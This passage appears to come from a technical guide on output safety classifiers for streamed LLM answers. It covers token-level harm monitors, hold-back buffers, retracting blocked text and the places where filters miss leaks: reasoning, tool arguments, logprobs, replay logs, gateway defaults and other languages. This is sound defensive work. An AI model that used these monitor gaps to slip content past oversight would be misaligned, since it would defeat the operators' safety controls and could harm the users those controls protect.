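During training, the monitor has one part that scores each token and another that scores the complete answer. A third term in the training penalises disagreement between them:

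$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the harm score for the complete answer and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token. If the complete answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is also 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Training with this penalty makes the token scores reflect where the answer is heading. After training, the researchers remove the part that scores complete answers, because the complete answer isn't available during streaming.

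In use, the monitor stops an answer once it has flagged four tokens, which need not be consecutive. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold from one token to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The three versions of the monitor reached macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9. The best classifier that read complete answers reached 98.2, so working on a stream lowered the score only slightly on this test set.

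Li and colleagues report a score above 0.95 after the monitor has processed only 18% of the tokens on average. That average covers only harmful answers, since a harmless answer passes only once the monitor has processed all of it. About half of the harmful answers were stopped within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words, so if the service sends text before checking it, the user has already received about 75 words at the 18% point, although some of them may be a harmless introduction.

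The monitor did less well on other people's data. *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper that presents a rival classifier, tested the monitor's largest version on eight sets of answers. The monitor's F1 score was 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 over all eight.

### Qwen3Guard and sampled continuations

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a different way to label where an answer becomes unsafe. For each beginning of a harmful answer, several language models wrote possible continuations, and a classifier for complete answers judged the results. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the team treated the beginning as possibly unsafe. A large language model then judged the beginning without guessing what would follow. The team marked the unsafe text as starting at the first token where both tests flagged the beginning, and gave every later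 token the same label.

This resembles the condition for safe release derived above, but with a far looser threshold. Exact agreement requires that none of the continuations fail. Under the team's rule, a beginning counts as safe even if 80% of its continuations fail. The team chose 85% because it matched human judgements of where unsafe text begins. That is a sensible target for deciding when to stop, but not what is safe to send.

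The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds a small scoring layer to a Qwen3 language model and classifies each token as it arrives. It flags an answer after two suspicious tokens in a row. It processes each token only once, so its processing time grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. On English answers, its average F1 score was two to three points below that of the Qwen3Guard version that checks complete answers.

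The team also measured whether the classifier stopped at the right place. People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. The classifier was slower when the text included the model's reasoning, which is long and loosely structured. In 569 such cases, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

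A service can use such a classifier to repair an answer instead of ending it. In one experiment, the server held back 40 tokens. When the classifier flagged something, the server discarded the unsafe text and had the model try again, up to five times. The share of safe answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second.

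### Classifiers that forecast harm

Developers can also train a classifier to stop an answer before any harmful text appears. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers include one that scores every token of an answer and ends generation when the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic generated the training examples from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, Anthropic trained the classifier on the beginnings of answers and gave each beginning the label of its complete answer.

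Such a classifier learns to estimate $\rho(p)$. If 30% of the training answers with a certain beginning turn out harmful, the score that best fits the data is 0.3. The classifier can therefore react to an introduction that usually leads to something dangerous, even if the introduction itself is harmless. However, stopping every answer with a score of 0.3 would stop seven harmless answers for every three harmful ones.

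Kavumba and colleagues built their filters on the same idea, training them to predict how harmful the likely continuations are. This training doesn't require marking exactly where harm begins. They report that these filters caught more unsafe answers in time than a comparable classifier trained on marked boundaries.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A streaming classifier can get good results by recognising a dangerous prompt and flagging whatever answer follows, because in most training data a harmful answer is harmful from its first word. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set for *HaloGuard 2.0* began with safe text. FineHarm has a similar weakness. Only 160 of its harmful answers responded to a harmless prompt, so a classifier that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt and passed all the others would be right 79% of the time.

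HaloGuard's developers tested for this with 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one answer turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of their classifier flagged only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it did flag a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began, because it was mostly judging the prompt.

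They then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more answers, pairing every safe answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt. About half of the harmful answers began safely. The final classifier averages the parameters of the original and the retrained copy. On six public test sets, it flagged 14.3% of the safe answers and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. These figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the developers built the additional training data partly from the classifier's errors on the same six sets, though they excluded the test answers themselves.

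Averaging improved the overall score but made the classifier worse at detecting harm that starts partway through a response. In an earlier round of training, the averaged version caught 47.6% of such cases, while the retrained copy alone caught 72.6%. An operator concerned about answers that start out harmless might prefer the retrained copy despite its lower overall score.

This affects how to read claims of early detection. Yu and colleagues trained their filter on answers cut off after a sampled sentence, and it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. Of the unsafe answers that the *PGuard* classifier detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. Both figures count from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so a classifier that judged only the prompt could score well. Neither classifier seems to rely on the prompt alone,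 since both flagged few safe answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous (4.6% for Yu and colleagues, and at most 2.4% for the versions of *PGuard* that take earlier text into account). But the Qwen team's comparison with the first unsafe sentence is a better measure of timing.

### False alarms in everyday use

*PGuard* provides the most useful comparison of false alarms because it ran several classifiers on the same answers. Its own classifier reads the internal states of the model that writes the answer, so it doesn't need a second language model. It slows a very large model by about 2% or less, but only someone who runs the model can use it. The paper treats its samples from Alpaca (simple instructions with answers) and WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) as harmless.

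| Classifier | Average F1, eight test sets | Alpaca answers flagged | WildChat answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, complete answers | 0.866 | 0.46% | 3.94% |
| *PGuard*, on Qwen3-8B | 0.858 | 0.21% | 4.43% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.830 | 0.12% | 1.94% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 0.782 | 1.48% | 9.06% |
| *NExT-Guard* | 0.634 | 0.43% | 8.10% |

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard raised the fewest false alarms here, but it did worse on harder material. Yu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 15.3% of safe answers on five safety test sets, with an average of 9.3%, compared with 7.4% for their own filter.

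Even a false positive rate of 1.94% would stop many harmless answers on a busy service. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those. Out of a million answers, it would stop 900 harmful ones and about 19,400 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 20 stopped answers would be harmful.

*PGuard* describes a system in which a slower classifier reviews only the answers that a fast one has flagged. On Alpaca, this review reduced the share of blocked answers from 0.215% to 0.056%. The server can pause the stream during the review, so only users with flagged answers have to wait. The slower classifier can't catch anything that the fast one missed, because it sees only flagged answers.

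Miss rates also vary by language. The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi, so a user may be able to evade a good classifier by asking in another language.

### How much text to hold back

Because a streaming classifier may react some tokens after the harm begins, *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short hold-back for the most serious kinds of content. If the classifier reacts $d$ tokens after the harm begins and the server always keeps the latest $h$ tokens unsent, the number of harmful tokens that escape is

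$$\max(0,\; d - h)$$

The reaction time $d$ includes the classifier's computation time. With a hold-back of 30 tokens, a classifier that reacts after 20 tokens lets no harmful text through, and one that reacts after 50 lets 20 tokens through. At 50 tokens per second, this hold-back delays the text by 0.6 seconds.

The Qwen team's measurements give a rough idea of how large $h$ should be. In nearly 86% of the answers without reasoning, the classifier reacted within the first unsafe sentence, so holding back one sentence would have kept it from the user. For text that includes reasoning, holding back 128 tokens, a delay of about 2.6 seconds, would have been enough in only about two thirds of cases.

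A hold-back stops only the harmful passage from reaching the client, so a service that relies on a streaming classifier should keep the harmless beginning in the final response, unless it is willing to hold the whole answer until the check is complete.

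## Stopping a stream after part of the answer has been sent

A service that sends text before its filter has judged the whole answer, as Azure does with its asynchronous filter, will sometimes have to withdraw text the client already has. In the office example, the filter's verdict arrived when the client held "The office safe opens with 739". The service can't take back those eight tokens, but it can withhold the last digit and stop other parts of the system from delivering the text again.

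### What to do when a verdict arrives late

The model may go on writing while the service reacts, so the steps have an order:

1. Stop sending text. The server marks the answer as blocked and discards anything it still holds, which it can do without waiting for another machine. If it first waited 0.2 seconds for the model's host to confirm a cancellation, ten more tokens would go out at 50 tokens per second.
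2. Cancel the generation. Otherwise the operator pays for text that nobody may read, and a log may collect it.
3. Send a terminal event, which closes the answer, and state in it that a filter stopped the answer.
4. Replace the displayed text with a notice. The client does this when it receives the terminal event.
5. Remove the partial answer from the conversation history, so that the model doesn't read it on the next turn.
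6. Record the verdict, the time and the last event sent.

Closing the connection to the model provider cancels an ordinary OpenAI response, but not one running in background mode, which is meant for tasks that take several minutes. In that mode, the model keeps working after the connection drops, and the developer has to send a separate cancel request to stop it. AI SDK's *Chatbot Resume Streams* gives a similar warning about chat applications that let users reload the page and rejoin an answer. These applications treat a closed connection as accidental, so they need a separate way to request a stop.

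For the office answer, the end of the stream might look like this:

```
id: 8
event: delta
data: {"answer": 0, "text": "9"}

id: 9
event: done
data: {"answer": 0, "finish_reason": "content_filter", "text": ""}

```

The `text` field in the terminal event holds the final response. It is empty here, so the page removes everything it has displayed. A service that withdrew only the digits would send "The office safe opens with" instead. The event shouldn't include the reason for the withdrawal, because a message such as "contains a safe code" would confirm to the visitor that 739 is genuine.

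A record of the last event sent gives an upper limit on what the client received, since the connection may have failed before that event arrived. If the record includes the text itself, the record is another stored copy to protect.

### Terminal events and stop reasons

Services differ in how they report why a stream ended. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists separate event types for responses that completed, failed or ended incomplete. Anthropic closes a message with the same `message_stop` event whether the model finished or a filter intervened. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, only the `message_delta` event gives the reason, so a client that waits only for `message_stop` cannot tell why the answer ended. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails ends a blocked stream with an error object whose code is `content_blocked`.

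| How the stream ends | Examples | What the client does with the text |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `end_turn`, `response.completed` | Keeps it |
| The answer reached a size limit | `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded` | Keeps it and adds a note that it is cut short |
| A filter stopped the answer | `refusal`, `content_filter`, `content_blocked` | Replaces it with the final response or a notice |
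| The request failed | `response.failed`, an `error` event | Marks it as unfinished and offers to try again |
| The connection closed with no terminal event | None | Marks it as unfinished and asks the server what happened |

A response can end as incomplete for reasons other than filtering, so the client has to check the reason before it shows a filtering notice. Over WebSocket, for example, an OpenAI response can end this way because the user sent a new instruction while the model was writing. Another response then follows automatically.

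Clients also need a rule for stop reasons they don't recognise. The sample handler in Anthropic's guide returns the text as a normal answer in that case, so a response blocked for a new reason would look like a success. Differences in spelling can cause the same problem. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses `maxTokens` for what Anthropic calls `max_tokens`, and code written for one would not recognise the other. It is safer to list the reasons that mean success and treat everything else as unfinished.

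### What a retraction can and cannot do

A retraction, such as the event that told Kimi's page to remove its search results, works only if the client follows it.

If the visitor saves the office stream to a file with curl, the file contains all eight deltas followed by the terminal event, and the service cannot delete them. A script that joins deltas can ignore the terminal event. A user can change the page's code so that it never removes anything, or record the screen, as the Reddit user did with DeepSeek's answer about the tanks. The server can ask the client to confirm that it removed the text, but a modified client can send the confirmation without removing anything. After a secret has leaked, the operator therefore has to assume that someone has it, which in the office example means changing the safe's code.

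A retraction is still useful for people who aren't trying to keep the text, because a model writes much faster than they read. Suppose a forbidden passage begins after 100 tokens, two seconds into the answer, and the verdict arrives 1.4 seconds later, the worst case for the 50-token chunks described earlier. By then the page has displayed nearly 130 words. Someone reading four words per second from the top has read about 14 of them, and the forbidden passage starts around word 76, so that reader never sees it if the page removes the text at once.

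The same reader would probably see a passage in the opening sentence. A retraction is also less useful when the filter flags the text only at the end of a long answer, as it did in the DeepSeek cases, or when the reader skips ahead. Even then it may prevent harm, for example by keeping someone from copying a wrong dose of medicine a minute later. The notice should make clear that a filter removed the answer, because an apology that looks like an ordinary reply leaves the reader unsure whether the missing text was wrong, forbidden or lost to a technical fault.

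### How Anthropic reports a blocked answer

Anthropic's API leaves most of these steps to the developer. A blocked response has the status 200, the stop reason "refusal" and an object called `stop_details`. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this object usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The area can be missing, so code should test the stop reason instead.

A refusal can arrive before the model has produced any output, in which case the response has no content, or partway through a stream. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output as incomplete. If the refusal comes mid-stream, it still bills them at the normal rate for the input and the output already streamed.

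Discarding the text is easy if the developer's server has held it until the stop reason arrived, but if the server has already relayed the deltas to a browser, the discarded text has leaked.

### Two final responses to one request

Developers can also use server-side fallback, a beta feature, to have another Claude model take over after a refusal. They can let Anthropic choose the model based on the policy area or name up to three models to try in order. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, not an overloaded server.

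The API keeps the partial text only if the client is streaming. Suppose a model has written 300 tokens of an answer about network security when the classifier stops it. If the client is streaming, the API closes the current block of text and inserts a marker called a fallback block. It then gives the 300 tokens to the fallback model, which continues from them on the same stream. Anthropic states that everything the client has already received remains valid. If the client is not streaming, the API omits the 300 tokens, and the fallback model answers without seeing them.

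| | Streamed request | Non-streamed request |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's 300 tokens | Stay in the answer | Are missing from the answer |
| What the fallback model reads | The request and the partial text | The request only |
| Position of the fallback block | After the partial text | Before all the text |
| Final text | An answer begun by one model and finished by another | An answer written entirely by the fallback model |

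When a response is streamed, the client already has the partial text. If the fallback model started again on the same stream, the reader would see two openings unless the client removed the first, which the API cannot make it do. Continuing from the partial text gives the reader one unbroken answer. Without streaming, nobody has seen the partial text, so the API can drop it.

The drawback is that a single request can have two different final responses, one of which contains text that a classifier interrupted. The fallback model may also continue in a direction it would not have taken if it had started the response.

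The 300 tokens count as a streaming leak if the standard is the non-streamed response, which omits them, but not if it is the final streamed response, which still contains them. The streamed response is the fairer standard for Anthropic's API, which openly keeps the text, but the non-streamed one is right for a developer whose own policy is to withhold everything a classifier interrupted.

Such a developer can make non-streamed requests and replay the finished answers, as in Assuncao's design. The developer can also discard the partial text, retract anything the browser has already received, and send the original request to a different model. A component in Anthropic's client library retries automatically by resending the original request and adding the new events to the open stream, so developers may want to test whether the new answer starts over after the old text.

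In a non-streamed response, the `usage.iterations` list gives the number of output tokens for each attempt, including the one that ended in a refusal. If that attempt has 300 output tokens and the response contains only the fallback model's text, the API has omitted up to 300 tokens of text, since some of the tokens may be the model's reasoning. A developer can use these counts to estimate how often streamed and non-streamed responses would differ.

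Repeating a streamed test after a fallback may give a different result. For about an hour, the API keeps a record of which model served the conversation and tries to send later requests straight to that model. When it does, the original model writes nothing, so there is no partial text to keep.

A client can't treat the text before a fallback block as final until the stream ends. If every fallback model also declines, the answer ends in a refusal. If a fallback model is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and returns the preceding refusal.

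### Blocks that look like success

An application can mishandle a late block in several ways, and most of them cause no visible error at the time:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The client watches only for HTTP errors | The error rate stays low while users complain that answers break off |
| The client takes a missing terminal event for success | The database contains "complete" answers that end in mid-sentence |
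| The application sends the partial answer back as history | Harmless follow-up questions get refusals, or the model picks up the blocked text again |
| Reconnection or replay delivers the unfiltered copy | The blocked answer returns after a reload or appears on another device |

To make refusals visible, Anthropic recommends counting them separately from errors and raising an alert when the count diverges from the number of answers that a fallback model served. If a service had 500 refusals in a day and 480 fallback answers, 20 requests would have ended with no answer.

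A result labelled as a success may also be a refusal. In a batch job, Anthropic reports a refused item as "succeeded". Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, written for its agent toolkit, explains that both success and error results include a stop reason, so the client has to read it in either case. In Managed Agents, which runs agents on Anthropic's servers, a refused turn can have the ordinary stop reason "end_turn", so Anthropic tells developers to check `stop_details` as well.

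A client can guard against a missing terminal event by saving an answer as complete only after that event arrives. Some of OpenAI's sample programs do this by raising an error if a resumed stream ends without the event for a completed response. Anthropic's *Stream Events* describes a similar approach for Managed Agents. The deltas are only a preview, the final event contains the complete text, and a model request that ends early produces no final event. The client can display the deltas as they arrive and save only the final event.

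A missing terminal event is more dangerous when the client recovers from interruptions automatically. When a network fault interrupts a stream, Anthropic suggests saving the partial text and sending it back with an instruction to continue from there. If a server ends a blocked answer only by closing the connection, the client cannot tell the block from a fault, and its recovery code would prompt the model to finish the text that the filter had stopped.

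### Removing a blocked turn from the conversation

Deleting the partial answer from the history may not be enough, because the user's question is often what triggered the block. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole conversation, which is simple but discards every harmless turn before the block. Removing only the last question and the partial answer keeps those earlier turns.

After a successful fallback, the developer has to keep the partial text. Anthropic wants the next request to include the text from both models, with the fallback block in its original place. The developer removes only certain other material that came before the block, such as the original model's reasoning and any calls to the developer's own tools. Code that deletes all partial text after every classifier intervention would therefore damage these conversations.

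A good general solution is to keep two histories, as a Google client library does. The library sends its curated history, which contains only valid turns, with later requests. Its comprehensive history also includes invalid and empty outputs. The library returns the comprehensive history by default, so a developer who builds requests by hand has to ask for the curated one.

A stop button can put blocked text back into the history. In the design that AI SDK recommends, pressing the button makes the page send its copy of the partial answer to the server, which saves it. If the filter blocks the answer at the same moment, that copy may arrive just after the server has removed the text. AI SDK warns developers not to let an old copy from the client overwrite a newer message from the server. The server should also reject any copy of an answer that it has marked as blocked.

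### How SSE reconnection works

A browser's EventSource reconnects when a stream ends, even if the answer was complete. WHATWG defines the procedure:

1. The server gives an event an identifier in a line that begins with `id:`, and the browser remembers the latest one.
2. When the connection closes, the browser waits and then repeats the request. The server can set the waiting time in milliseconds with a `retry:` line.
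3. The browser sends the remembered identifier in a header called `Last-Event-ID`, so that the server can continue after that event.
4. If the server replies with status 204, which means that there is no content, the browser stops reconnecting. The page can also close the EventSource itself.

This can deliver a retraction that a broken connection would otherwise have lost. If the office connection breaks just before event 9, the page still shows "739" without a notice. The browser reconnects with the identifier 8, and the server sends event 9, which clears the text. If the connection breaks in the middle of event 9, the browser discards the unfinished event and still requests everything after event 8. This works only if the server has stored the terminal event.

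Chat pages that use Fetch instead of EventSource need their own code or a library to reconnect after losing a stream. OpenAI numbers its events, so a client that has lost the stream of a background response can resume it by passing the last number it received as `starting_after`. Keep-alives are numbered separately, so the client has to ignore their numbers.

### Blocked text that returns on replay

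Reconnection can also deliver the blocked text again. The client supplies the identifier, so anyone can request everything after event 0. A user who reloads the page makes much the same request by accident, because the new page has no identifier to send.

Several libraries keep a copy of the stream so that a client can reconnect. TanStack's *Resumable Streams* describes one that writes every chunk to a log before delivering it, then replays the log to a client that reconnects. The log can therefore contain more than the client received. If the output filter sits between the log and the client, and replays bypass the filter, a reload could reveal the whole code, 7391, even though the original connection carried only three of its digits. A filter that checks text before release should run before the text enters the log.

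The log is also separate from the stored conversation. The library in assistant-ui's *Resumable Streams* saves the stream's encoded bytes, so removing a message from the conversation database would not change what the library replays. AI SDK's recommended setup replays the whole stream from the beginning by default, and several clients can follow the same stream at once. If a user has the conversation open on a laptop and a phone, the retraction has to reach both.

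The server can prevent these replays by checking whether it has blocked the answer before it reads the log:

```python
def resume(answer, last_id):
    if answer.end and last_id >= answer.end.id:
        return 204, []
    if answer.blocked:
        return 200, [answer.end]
    return 200, [e for e in answer.log if e.id > last_id]
```

Here `answer.end` is the terminal event, which the server must store at the same moment it sets `blocked`. A client that already has this event gets status 204. Any other client that asks for a blocked answer gets only the terminal event, whatever identifier it sends. Because that event contains the final response, a newly loaded page can display the correct text without any of the deltas. If the answer is still in progress, the server sends the missing events and then continues with new ones. Mercure, a server that pushes events to browsers, comes with similar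 advice for gaps that a replay can't fill, which is to keep the authoritative version in the application's database and send a fresh copy.

A reconnection can also make a service count the same block twice. With TanStack's library, the client reconnects by sending the original request again. The library doesn't rerun the model, but any other code attached to the request, including code that counts blocks, runs again unless the developer prevents it.

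Logs of this kind usually expire, but that is weak protection because a user whose answer has just vanished is likely to reload the page within seconds. OpenAI keeps the data for roughly ten minutes for background responses that a developer has chosen not to store.

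## Applying the same filter to reasoning, tool calls, search results and stored copies

A service can remove a blocked answer from the page, the history and the replay log while another part of the stream still contains the same information. Suppose the office assistant shows its reasoning, the text in which a model works through a question before answering. The reasoning includes "The safe code is 7391, but visitors shouldn't have it", and the answer is "Please ask at reception." The output filter finds no digits in the answer and passes it, but the visitor opens the reasoning panel and reads the code there.

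The filter classified the answer correctly, but the developer had connected it only to the answer field. This isn't a streaming leak as defined earlier, because no filter withheld the reasoning and it remains in the final response. It would become one if the service removed the reasoning afterwards, though the visitor has the code in either case.

Besides the answer text, OpenAI's streams have separate event types for reasoning, reasoning summaries, tool arguments, program code, unfinished images and citations. A filter that checks only the answer-text events misses all of these.

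### Reasoning that the filter never reads

Some commercial filters skip reasoning by design. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's filters cover model responses except for reasoning blocks. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes language-model filters that receive only the text of the answer, without the reasoning, tool calls or images.

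Reasoning comes before the answer, so checking the answer is too late to keep the reasoning from reaching the client. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 600-token answer, at 50 tokens per second. The answer begins after 20 seconds, and by then a streaming client has all the reasoning. If the service held everything until a filter had checked both parts, the user would wait 32.4 seconds for the first text.

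The service can check the model's reasoning in chunks, as it would an answer. If users don't need to read the reasoning, the simplest solution is to keep it on the server and show a fixed message such as "Working". A summary of the reasoning needs its own check, because it is newly generated text and may reword a secret.

A filter will probably flag reasoning more often than answers, since the reasoning may mention forbidden material that the answer then leaves out. In the office example, the service should drop the reasoning and still send "Please ask at reception." Loosening the filter for reasoning would cause fewer blocks but let the code through.

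### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for subjects that DeepSeek-R1 covered in its reasoning but left out of its answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask the model, almost entirely in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they also used 20 topics unrelated to China, including the blockage of the Suez Canal and "Florida Man".

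They split each topic into keywords and calculated a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic keywords in the answer}}{\text{topic keywords in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

If the reasoning contains four of the keywords and the answer contains one, the score is 25. A score of 0 means the answer contains none of them.

| Result | Topics | Share of all 646 |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, "Content Exists Risk" | 4 | 0.6% |
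| Empty reply, with no reasoning | 8 | 1.2% |
| Keywords in the reasoning but none in the answer | 72 | 11.1% |
| Keywords in both | 562 | 87.0% |

The paper describes the 72 cases as 11.1% of the non-empty replies, but 72 would be 11.4% of them. The cases were most common in replies about the legal system, politics and history, and there were none in replies about technology or the environment.

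None of the 20 comparison topics scored 0, but this is limited evidence because the sample is small. If the model dropped all the keywords from 11.1% of its answers on such topics, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no case in 20. The full range of scores is better evidence, because sensitive topics scored significantly lower than comparison topics, both for specific events and for broader subjects.

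The score is crude. An answer that discusses a protest without using any of the topic's words scores 0, and one that repeats the topic's name but says nothing of substance scores well.

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues prompted another model, DeepSeek-V3, with R1's reasoning and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. For 52 of the topics about specific events, V3's reply contained the word "transparency" and R1's answer didn't. They see this as a sign of suppression. But the word most often missing from R1's answers was the Chinese for "review" or "comment", which V3 might well use if it mistook the reasoning for an essay it was meant to assess, so some of the differences may come from the test itself.

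Neither test can show whether the model left the material out or a filter removed it. It would be a streaming leak only if a filter removed text that had already been sent, which a recording of the stream could reveal. R1's weights are public, so a tester can also run the model outside DeepSeek's service. If the same material is still missing, the service's filter isn't needed to explain the omission.

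The 72 cases show that a developer who displays the reasoning may give users material that the answer avoids, whatever the cause, but they don't show any streaming leaks.

### Holding a tool call until its arguments are complete

A tool call is a model's request for the application to run a function, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. The model writes the function's name and arguments, usually as JSON, a text format for structured data. Suppose the office assistant uses an email tool to send the visitor a message containing the safe code, then answers "I've emailed you the details." A filter that checks only the answer would miss the leaked code.

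A retraction can't undo a tool call that has already sent an email, so the server has to hold the whole call until its arguments are complete and have passed the filter.

Incomplete arguments can have a different meaning from the full ones. If a size limit cuts off a call to delete `/files/lobby/old` after the word "lobby", the remaining text names the entire lobby folder. Such a fragment is normally invalid JSON, so the program will fail to read it. But Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* mentions repairing partial input as an alternative to repeating the request. A repair that only added the missing quotation mark and bracket would produce a valid instruction to delete the wrong folder. For any tool that changes something, the server should repeat the request instead.

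By default, Anthropic holds each tool argument until its value is complete and checks that it is valid JSON. A developer can turn this off with the `eager_input_streaming` setting, which delivers long arguments sooner. The default check covers only the format, so it would pass a well-formed email containing the safe code. With either setting, the application should join the fragments and read the result only when the block ends.

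The filter also has to check the decoded values, because JSON allows several ways of writing the same character. A search for "7391" in the raw text would miss `"\u0037391"`, which becomes "7391" when the program decodes it.

Filters for ordinary answers may not cover tool calls. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* warns that Bedrock's filter for personal details does not check the arguments a model writes or the results the application sends back. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes how to add these checks. One runs just before each tool and cancels the call if the filter flags it, and another runs after the tool and replaces a forbidden result before the agent receives it.

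The sample code for the first check has a gap. It sends an argument to the filter only if the value is a plain string. Anthropic's example of a tool that writes a file takes the text as a list of lines, so this code would let the entire contents through unchecked. It would also skip the code 7391 if the model wrote it as a number. A short Python function can collect every value, however deeply it is nested:

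```python
def values(item):
    if isinstance(item, dict):
        for key, value in item.items():
            yield key
            yield from values(value)
    elif isinstance(item, list):
        for value in item:
            yield from values(value)
    else:
        yield str(item)
```

The server can join these values and send them to the filter together. This matters because an email's recipient may determine whether its body is acceptable. AWS's sample instead checks each argument separately.

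OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has other gaps that a developer could overlook. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, checks on the user's input run alongside the model by default, so a tool may run before a check fails. Setting `runInParallel` to false prevents this. Checks on output run only for the last agent in a chain. Checks attached to tools cover functions that the developer wrote, but not tools hosted by OpenAI or built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

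OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. For sensitive actions, the developer can also require a person's approval. The run then pauses before the tool executes, and the application can save the run's state and resume it once someone has decided.

Holding a tool call adds less delay than holding an answer. Forty tokens of arguments take 0.8 seconds to write, but the application can't run the tool until they are complete, so the check adds only the filter's own time, 0.4 seconds in the earlier examples. Cisco documents a gateway that releases text during the stream after quick pattern checks, but holds the pieces of a tool call until the stream has ended.

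### Search results, titles, probabilities and debugging fields

The remaining fields arrive at different times, so they need different treatment:

| Field | When it usually arrives | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Before the answer | Filter titles, excerpts and addresses; hold them until the answer passes if the links would reveal what it withholds |
| Citations | During the answer | Filter titles, file names and addresses; remove them along with any text they support |
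| Suggested follow-up questions | After the answer | Generate them only from released text, then filter them |
| Chat title | During or after the first answer | The same as for follow-up questions |
| Unfinished images | While the model draws | Run an image filter before release, since a text filter can't read them |
| Token probabilities | With each delta | Leave them out whenever the service filters the text |
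| Debugging fields | With an error or at the end | Keep them on the server |

Kimi's search results reached the client before a block because they were sent first. Conversation titles and follow-up questions can remain after the answer is removed. If a service generates them from the unfiltered text, a visitor may find a conversation called "Safe code 7391" in the sidebar, or a button labelled "Does 7391 also open the archive?" These texts are only a few words long, so the server can check each one in full before sending it.

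OpenAI gives a web citation's start and end positions in the answer. If the filter replaces "7391" with "[code]", everything after it moves by two characters, and later citations will point to the wrong words unless the server adjusts them. The name of a cited file, such as "safe-codes.pdf", may also reveal something that the answer leaves out.

Token probabilities can undo masking completely. OpenAI's text events have a field for the probability of each token, which can also list alternatives that the model considered. Here is a simplified, invented event from a server that masks the text but forwards this field:

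```
{"delta": "[code]",
 "logprobs": [{"token": "7391", "top_logprobs": ["7391", "secret"]}]}
```

The page displays "[code]", but the client has still received the number. The list of alternative tokens can reveal the number even if the answer needs no masking. If the model writes "The code is secret", the list may show "7391" as the model's second choice for the last word, and a filter that reads only the answer would miss it.

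The events that close an answer can also leak filtered text. OpenAI repeats the text when a stretch of it ends, and again in the events that close the content part and the output item containing that part. A server that masks the deltas but forwards these events unfiltered will still send the original text to the client.

Debugging fields often contain the text that triggered the filter. When Bedrock masks a phone number, its diagnostic record still includes the original in a field called `match`. AWS does this so that applications can use the detected value. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* also lists a diagnostic field for the model's output. An application that forwards the whole record to the browser sends the user the text that the filter removed.

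### Gateways with gaps in their output checks

Many companies send their model requests through a gateway, which forwards them to providers and applies shared rules. Some gateways check only part of the traffic, even though a gateway seems a natural place for an output filter.

Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* connects Kong's gateway to Amazon's filters and checks only the input by default. An earlier version, described in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails*, has the same default. No answer goes through the filter until someone changes the setting `guarding_mode` to `OUTPUT` or `BOTH`. An operator who tests the setup with a forbidden question will see an error and may wrongly conclude that answers are filtered too.

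To test the output check, the operator needs a harmless question that produces a forbidden answer. Kong uses "bananaphone" as an example of a blocked word, so the operator could ask the model to write "banana" and "phone" as a single word. A filter that looks for an exact match would pass the question and should reject the answer.

Even with output checks on, an endpoint may handle streaming and non-streaming requests differently. Databricks rejects a streaming request if the endpoint has an output filter. It also rejects requests for several answers at once in the API formats that allow them. For two of those formats, its filter reads only the first answer, so the rest would go out unchecked if the request were accepted. The rejections are inconvenient for developers, but they find out immediately that the request isn't supported.

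Whether Cloudflare's gateway can block a streamed answer depends on the address the developer uses. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* explains that when a request goes to the gateway's own address, the gateway collects the streamed answer, checks it and returns it in one piece. Under the company's REST API, the filter still checks the answer and logs the verdict, but the client receives the full stream regardless of the verdict. Two applications with identical filter settings can therefore have different protection, and a logged violation doesn't prove that the gateway blocked the answer.

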